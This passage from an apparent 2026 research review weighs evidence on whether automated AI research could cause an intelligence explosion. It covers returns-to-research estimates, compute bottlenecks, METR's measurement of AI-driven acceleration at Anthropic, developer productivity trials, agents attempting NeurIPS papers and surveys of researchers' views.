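| Linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (efficiency in the use of data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general (a very rough estimate by Eth and Davidson) | 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's leading AI systems, and its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Eth and Davidson raise the figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because most of the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress happened while researchers were getting more and more chips. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion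 at 30 to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and nobody intervenes. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are educated guesses, and each is large enough to move r across 1.

Newer estimates do not settle the question either. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months, assuming the average of the central estimates and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

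The inputs to that calculation imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months, which is still very fast. The larger uncertainty is whether r would stay above 1 on a fixed stock of chips.

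### Would the extra researchers wait for chips?

James Bradbury's example of academics suggests that a lack of chips would hold back automated researchers. Academics are numerous but lack chips, and about a thousand people at AI companies were responsible for most of the progress in the best models' algorithms. Aschenbrenner doubted the comparison, partly because he thought only a few thousand of the academics were good enough to count. Academics also often test a new method against a badly tuned version of the old one, so nobody can tell whether the new one is better. These are good reasons not to rely on the comparison, but they don't show that researchers could do without the chips.

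Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If a company responds to such a change by shifting most of its spending to computing power, the two are substitutes, meaning one can easily replace the other. If it has to keep buying both in similar proportions, they are complements. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

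In their first model, Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing power equally and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and whether an explosion follows depends on r. In the second model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which would be the case if only large experiments showed what works on large models. They then estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

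With any elasticity below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each new idea to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because under it human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

Even with a limit, the speedup could be large. If chips and labour have equal weight in a standard version of this model, an unlimited number of researchers would only double research output at an elasticity of 0.5, but would raise it 16-fold at 0.8.

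The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements and websites. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the share of computing power that goes to research, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This affects the second model most, because using a constant share amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

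The two models differ on whether small experiments can show what will work on a large scale. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that once took a data centre. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't help, because the same software also makes the best models more advanced, and the experiments have to keep up with them.

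Aschenbrenner expected AI to get around this by learning to predict the result of a large experiment from a small one, or from the first 1% of a training run. In the second model, researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions as AI models advanced. They can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this will go. The shortage of chips is the most serious objection, because it could stop an explosion even if AI were an excellent researcher and good ideas were plentiful.

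### Can people hold up the rest?

Eth and Davidson point out that if AI does 95% of a researcher's tasks, people can all move to the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before. Progress could become up to 20 times as fast, but the tasks left to people would then limit it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of those tasks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked out how fast that has to happen. Most earlier models treat research effort as a single quantity, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace any strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress:

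- **Efficiency** is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already handle.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can handle at all. In the model, this share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the tasks it has already mastered, but people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1.

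Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how quickly efficiency improves. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the simulations where it improved most slowly, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. On these figures, the number of AI researchers that the chips can run is more likely to limit progress than the last tasks are.

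The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, which the AI 2027 team stopped using as its main guide because nobody could say which horizon amounts to full automation. If real research contains tasks much harder to automate than METR's, the estimate is too high. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. The 49% is therefore the chance that AI labour can replace human labour quickly enough. The chance of an actual software intelligence explosion has to be lower if a shortage of chips for either purpose could prevent one.

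*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model and reaches a similar conclusion, finding that unautomated tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Progress in other technologies and research funding from a growing economy also contribute to this result, so it supports the possibility of a wider explosion more than one driven by software alone. As Chan and colleagues note, there are still no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

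### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten the run. Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company can finish in a third of the time and still use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The total time then stays under 20 months, however many runs there are. If each run takes 75% as long, the total stays under eight months.

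This works only if r stays above 1 after the company has used some of its gains to save time. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the step from the first fully automated researchers to superhuman AI take up to three times as long. Companies can also improve a model after its main training instead of training a new one, though there is little evidence about how much improvement this allows.

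Aschenbrenner suggested instead that a company might do only one or two big training runs during the explosion and save up its discoveries for them. He found this "kind of scary", because each new model would be much more intelligent than the last, with nothing in between for people to learn from.

Ord shows that the time needed for each round of improvement also determines what kind of growth is possible. Progress can't become infinite by a certain date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. In the example with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the twenty-first doubling would take about nine hours, which is too fast for a company that needs even a day to train and install the next model.

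By then, however, software would be a million times more efficient than at the start. Ord's result gives good reason to doubt a mathematical singularity, but much less reason to doubt that AI could go far past the human level within a year or two. Ord also describes growth that keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite, which would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

### Do the ideas run out?

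Researchers can make each discovery only once, and AI companies have already made some of the easy ones. For instance, they have learned to remove duplicated text from training data and to better balance model size against the amount of data. Estimates of r account for this growing difficulty, but they are based on a period when computing power was increasing rapidly. According to Chan and colleagues, some inventions help mainly at a large scale. The transformer design used in language models, for example, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power for training and relatively small gains when there is little. If the number of chips stopped increasing, there might be fewer such inventions left to find, and r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

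Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will gradually slow the self-improvement loop, because adding AI agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that further progress gets harder as science understands intelligence better. But the economic models already account for duplicated work and new ideas getting harder to find, so the objection needs a reason to expect these effects to be worse than the estimates allow.

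Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, argued in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to become about five to ten times as strong just to keep itself going. He saw no runaway acceleration in the data. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

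Naam's figure is evidence against the view that AI progress is already sustaining itself, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do all of the research. While people still make the important decisions, better AI speeds up only part of the research, so the feedback loop should look weak until shortly before people are no longer needed. Chan and colleagues also concluded that month that AI had not reached the threshold for an explosion, but they thought newer systems were probably approaching it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence that progress has accelerated. The estimate does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding chips.

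### What data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that AI companies could measure. The most important is how quickly efficiency is improving. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Companies could also test how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on such matters, and say that a better estimate of r requires knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

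Other disagreements are about how to model research. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same 27 observations by changing what counts as an experiment. More data of the same kind would make each answer more precise but wouldn't help decide between them. Most estimates of r measure how efficiently companies can train a model, whereas the number of AIs a company can put to work on research depends on how efficiently it can run them. Nobody has a good way to convert greater intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers.

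Economists have also tested these models mainly on industries that grew by a few percent a year. Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to a million-fold increase in research effort. The models may not hold that far outside the evidence, particularly if many problems have to be solved one after another. Predictions of an explosion and of a fizzle both come from these models, so both are less certain.

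Two economists who work with METR and co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examine possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments in a note published by METR (2026). They find no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it is a much weaker claim than that an explosion is likely. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the improvement of algorithms. Companies can already start to measure this, because AI is doing part of their research.

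## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

People have tried to measure AI's effect on the speed of AI research in three ways: counting the share of code that AI writes, estimating how much faster people work with AI, and tracking how quickly a company's models improve. A large gain on one measure can go with a small gain on another. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code, and AI then does all of it instantly. AI's share of the code is 100%, but the engineer is only twice as fast, because the rest of the job takes just as long. If the engineers also have to wait for experiments to finish on the same chips as before, the company's models improve less than twice as fast.

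AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, therefore guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code. A reader objected that this would require a large drop in code quality, which good companies would notice when they check code before accepting it, but code can work well and still have little value.

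An intelligence explosion depends on how fast models improve. That rate is the hardest of these measures to attribute to AI, because models also improve when a company buys more chips or hires more people.

### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that AI made the programmers it studied slower. Researchers at METR gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude models.

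Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial was barely large enough to detect a slowdown. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speedup.

These developers knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and they were not doing AI research. The tools also improved quickly. In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

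METR does not trust these results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back some of their tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, so the trial missed the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial measured, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

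### What does 80% of the code mean?

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders had spoken of 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The remaining 20% includes files that ordinary software generates automatically, so people were writing less than that.

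The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, and one of its own examples helps explain why. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents it as work that would not have been done otherwise. If so, it was probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

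Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams in March how much more they produced with its new model, Mythos Preview, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. Outsiders were more doubtful:

- METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.
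- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spelled out what the claim would mean if people took it literally. Anthropic would be as well off with no AI at all and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considered this very unlikely.
- *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speedup for research engineering at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and at about 1.6 a few months later.

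There is a case for a higher number. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times as much code would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. All the standard economic models he tried gave a more than twofold speedup for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. The result also depends heavily on the condition about quality, although many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was about as good as people's by then.

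Now that coding is faster, other steps are holding up the work. Anthropic reports that Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the pace of progress at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did this work inside the company between August 12 and October 29, and their combined hours came to 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models for its analysis.

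The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR could include models that Anthropic had never released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it dated them by the day most employees got access, but did not test them itself. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone would have allowed, in which there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress.

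The estimate is still very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

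The tests are also becoming less useful. Anthropic's models do so well on many of its benchmarks that there is little room left to show improvement. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

#### How much of it was AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic told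 METR that they saw "signs of life".

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

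The redactions weaken the 80% figure more than the 1.9 figure. METR published its benchmark analysis, so outsiders can examine the method and see how the result changes with different choices. But its reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, and without them the finding is only that one company is making faster progress.

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation in other ways too. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

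It did criticize the company, however. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa recounts, the company's private version gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

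#### From faster models to faster people

A doubling of overall progress may require a much larger speedup of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned backwards from the published result:

1. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.
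2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips don't grow any faster, the researchers' speedup has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that researchers must be working about ten times as fast.

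Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which fits the calculation. But small changes in the assumed overall pace of progress greatly change the result. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, an overall pace 1.3 times the normal one requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast. At 3 times the normal pace, those figures rise to 5 and 25, even before the third step of the calculation. METR considered any overall pace in that range possible.

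| Period | People | Speed with AI (1 = without AI) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open-source developers | 0.84 | Randomised trial |
| Late 2025 | Open-source developers | 1.04 (new) and 1.2 (returning) | Randomised trial that missed many of the keenest AI users |
| Early 2026 | Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.4, then 1.6 | An outsider's judgement |
| March 2026 | Anthropic research staff | 4 | Their own estimates of output |
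| April to June 2026 | Anthropic researchers | More than 2 | Kwa's calculation from lines of code |
| October 2026 | Anthropic researchers | About 10 | Cotra's calculation from METR's estimate |

The figures tend to rise over time, but the methods also change. The low figures at the top come from timing people, and the high ones further down come from asking them or from economic models. AI surely helps far more than it did in early 2025, but it is much less clear how steep the rise has been.

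METR's finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people at the AI companies had been saying much the same for months.

### Can an agent write a NeurIPS paper?

Most of this evidence is about people working with AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a research project without people. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the answers were not online. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result as they would any other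 submission.

One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and full web access.

The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for a more readable draft. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, and a few minor findings interested the researchers.

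Both papers failed badly, scoring 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who reviewed that paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

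The agents could also consult an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later complained about. But it listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their money unspent. The conference would have rejected their papers for length alone. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

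Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, so the result suits their view. But the team published the reviews and most of the records so others could check them, and the scores were not close to the cutoff. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different agent software went wrong in nearly the same ways. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test them.

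### Good answers and good questions

METR's estimate and the NeurIPS study seem to conflict because they are about different kinds of work. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where success can be checked by a computer or against an answer key. The agents in the NeurIPS study had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle a question and when a result was good enough.

Anthropic's experiments show how good AI is at research when it is given a goal. The company regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs would not speed up this much, but the comparison between models is fair.

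In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

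With a score, an agent can try hundreds of things and keep whatever works. It can also detect when it has failed, which the NeurIPS agents were bad at doing on their own. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let a coding agent choose its own questions. The agent repeatedly produced complete papers whose results others could verify. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

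A company can greatly speed up its research without solving this problem, because its staff can choose the questions and leave most of the rest to AI. In July, for example, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about Sol does not mention this help. AI can therefore double the pace of research at Anthropic even if it cannot write an acceptable conference paper by itself.

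How much AI can speed up AI research depends on how much of that research consists of choosing good questions. Anthropic argues that really new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Anthropic is better placed to know, but it is describing the kind of work its product does well. If Anthropic is right, a test based on NeurIPS papers makes AI look further from automating research than it is.

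There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher could use such a model for a second opinion, but following it every time would often mean replacing a good choice with a worse one.

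### Are the forecasts on schedule?

*AI 2027* and "Situational Awareness" both give a schedule for how much AI speeds up research, which can be roughly compared with METR's estimate. The fictional company in *AI 2027* has a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. This multiplier counts only algorithmic progress, while METR's figure also reflects growth in computing power. Cotra calculates that a doubling of overall progress corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.5 to 3. On that basis, Anthropic would have nearly reached the scenario's January 2027 level by October 2026. Mowshowitz describes this as several months ahead of the scenario.

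Anthropic could also be on or behind AI 2027's schedule. If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, the multiplier is about 2.4, which is close to schedule. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the multiplier is at most 1.6, about where the scenario's fictional company was in early 2026. The baselines also differ, because AI 2027 compares its company with one that has no AI help, whereas METR compares Anthropic with its own past, when AI was already helping a little. In the summer, the AI 2027 team thought the scenario had AI speeding up research too early, but METR's estimate is a reason to reconsider that.

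Aschenbrenner expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27, and by at least three a year later. METR's central estimate is at the top of his range for 2026/27. If he meant progress in algorithms, the subject of that chapter of his essay, Anthropic may already be close to the pace he expected for 2027/28.

The AI systems are less advanced than this suggests. Aschenbrenner thought a threefold speedup would come when AI could do more than 90% of a researcher's job. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, and the NeurIPS agents could not run a project well. *AI 2027* fits this evidence better, because at a multiplier of 3 its researchers are still in charge and each manages a team of AIs. Perhaps people with good AI tools can achieve more than Aschenbrenner assumed, or benchmark scores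 may exaggerate how much faster progress has become.

The largest speedups in both forecasts are still ahead. In AI 2027, AI takes over nearly all the research in June 2027 and outperforms every human researcher by September. Mowshowitz quotes a similar forecast from the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and the work is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. To meet that timeline, AI would have to get much better within months at choosing questions and recognizing dead ends, the skills with the weakest evidence of progress.

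## Who accepts the idea, and do they all mean the same thing?

Far more people were discussing these forecasts in late 2026 than in 2024. It is hard to say how many more, because nobody seems to have published a count of how often "intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) appears in newspapers, research papers or company transcripts. The evidence of their spread is scattered, and includes conference workshops, press glossaries and a joint warning from senior scientists.

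### From workshops to glossaries

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) mentions a 2026 workshop called "AI with Recursive Self Improvement" at one of the largest machine learning conferences. An earlier workshop on a similar subject was more cautiously titled "Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision". Researchers can attend either without expecting an intelligence explosion, since most work in this field improves a system only within fixed limits.

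In June 2026 the education company DeepLearning.AI published an explainer called *RSI Is the New AGI*. Press attention peaked in September. According to Turing Post, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a post that got over 115 million views.

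Explainers followed within days. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) introduced RSI on September 15 as the industry's next buzzword after AGI. A week later, Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, defined it for Axios readers as an AI model producing improved successors with no people directing the work, and added that "we're not there yet". On the same day, Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) explained nine terms and warned that many of them have no agreed definition. In Germany, Der Spiegel (2026) reported that few ideas were exciting AI experts as much as RSI. Much of the September coverage came after a resignation and a warning of extinction, so it reflects alarm more than belief in the mechanism.

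### Researchers before the wave

AI researchers were already roughly evenly divided in 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53% of respondents to that year's survey by AI Impacts, a research group, thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. Some of them may have thought it slightly less likely than that, because the middle answer was a range that began at 41%. The question also assumed an AI that already did most research, so a respondent could consider an explosion likely while believing that no such AI would exist for another fifty years.

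### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to learn the reasons behind such answers. They had invited 182, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of industry.

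Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others. But sixteen of the 25 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 were both worried and doubtful. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

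Seventeen people described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. The agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers a year later failed in much the same way.

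According to the study's summary, 17 interviewees thought companies would increasingly keep their best research models to themselves. The detailed breakdown is less lopsided. Of the 20 people with a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. One former company researcher reasoned that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make it too valuable to rent out. A start-up founder countered that companies that have to raise $20 billion a year need products to show their investors.

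The reasons these 25 people gave are more useful than the study's percentages. The participants are not a representative sample of AI researchers, since most of those invited did not take part, and many who did were already working on the subject or knew someone who was. A single author developed the themes, and the team used Claude to sort the transcripts by position.

The study's definitions also affect its results. The interviewers asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. They had loosened an earlier standard, which required AI to replace any remote researcher at a company developing such models, to avoid steering people towards one scenario. But the coding tools of 2025 arguably met the looser standard already, so it is hard to tell exactly what the 20 participants were worried about. Field and colleagues report that participants used terms such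 as "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in similar ways, but the interviewers had given them a definition of "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up.

### Companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from existing methods to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers all said they regularly discussed self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

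Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. But they are also self-selected, because people who believe in the idea leave universities to work on it, and their employers gain from high expectations. Academics remember decades of broken promises in AI and work in a culture that rewards criticism. Each group can therefore explain why the other is mistaken, but these explanations don't settle whether there is a clear path.

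A professor from China told the interviewers that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. That was one person's impression, and it may soon have become outdated. By September 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and ByteDance had helped write *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that sorts recursive self-improvement into levels.

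Many people who follow AI closely remained unconvinced in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects reactions to Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, described himself as "not that RSI pilled", and Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School saw some marketing in the essay, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

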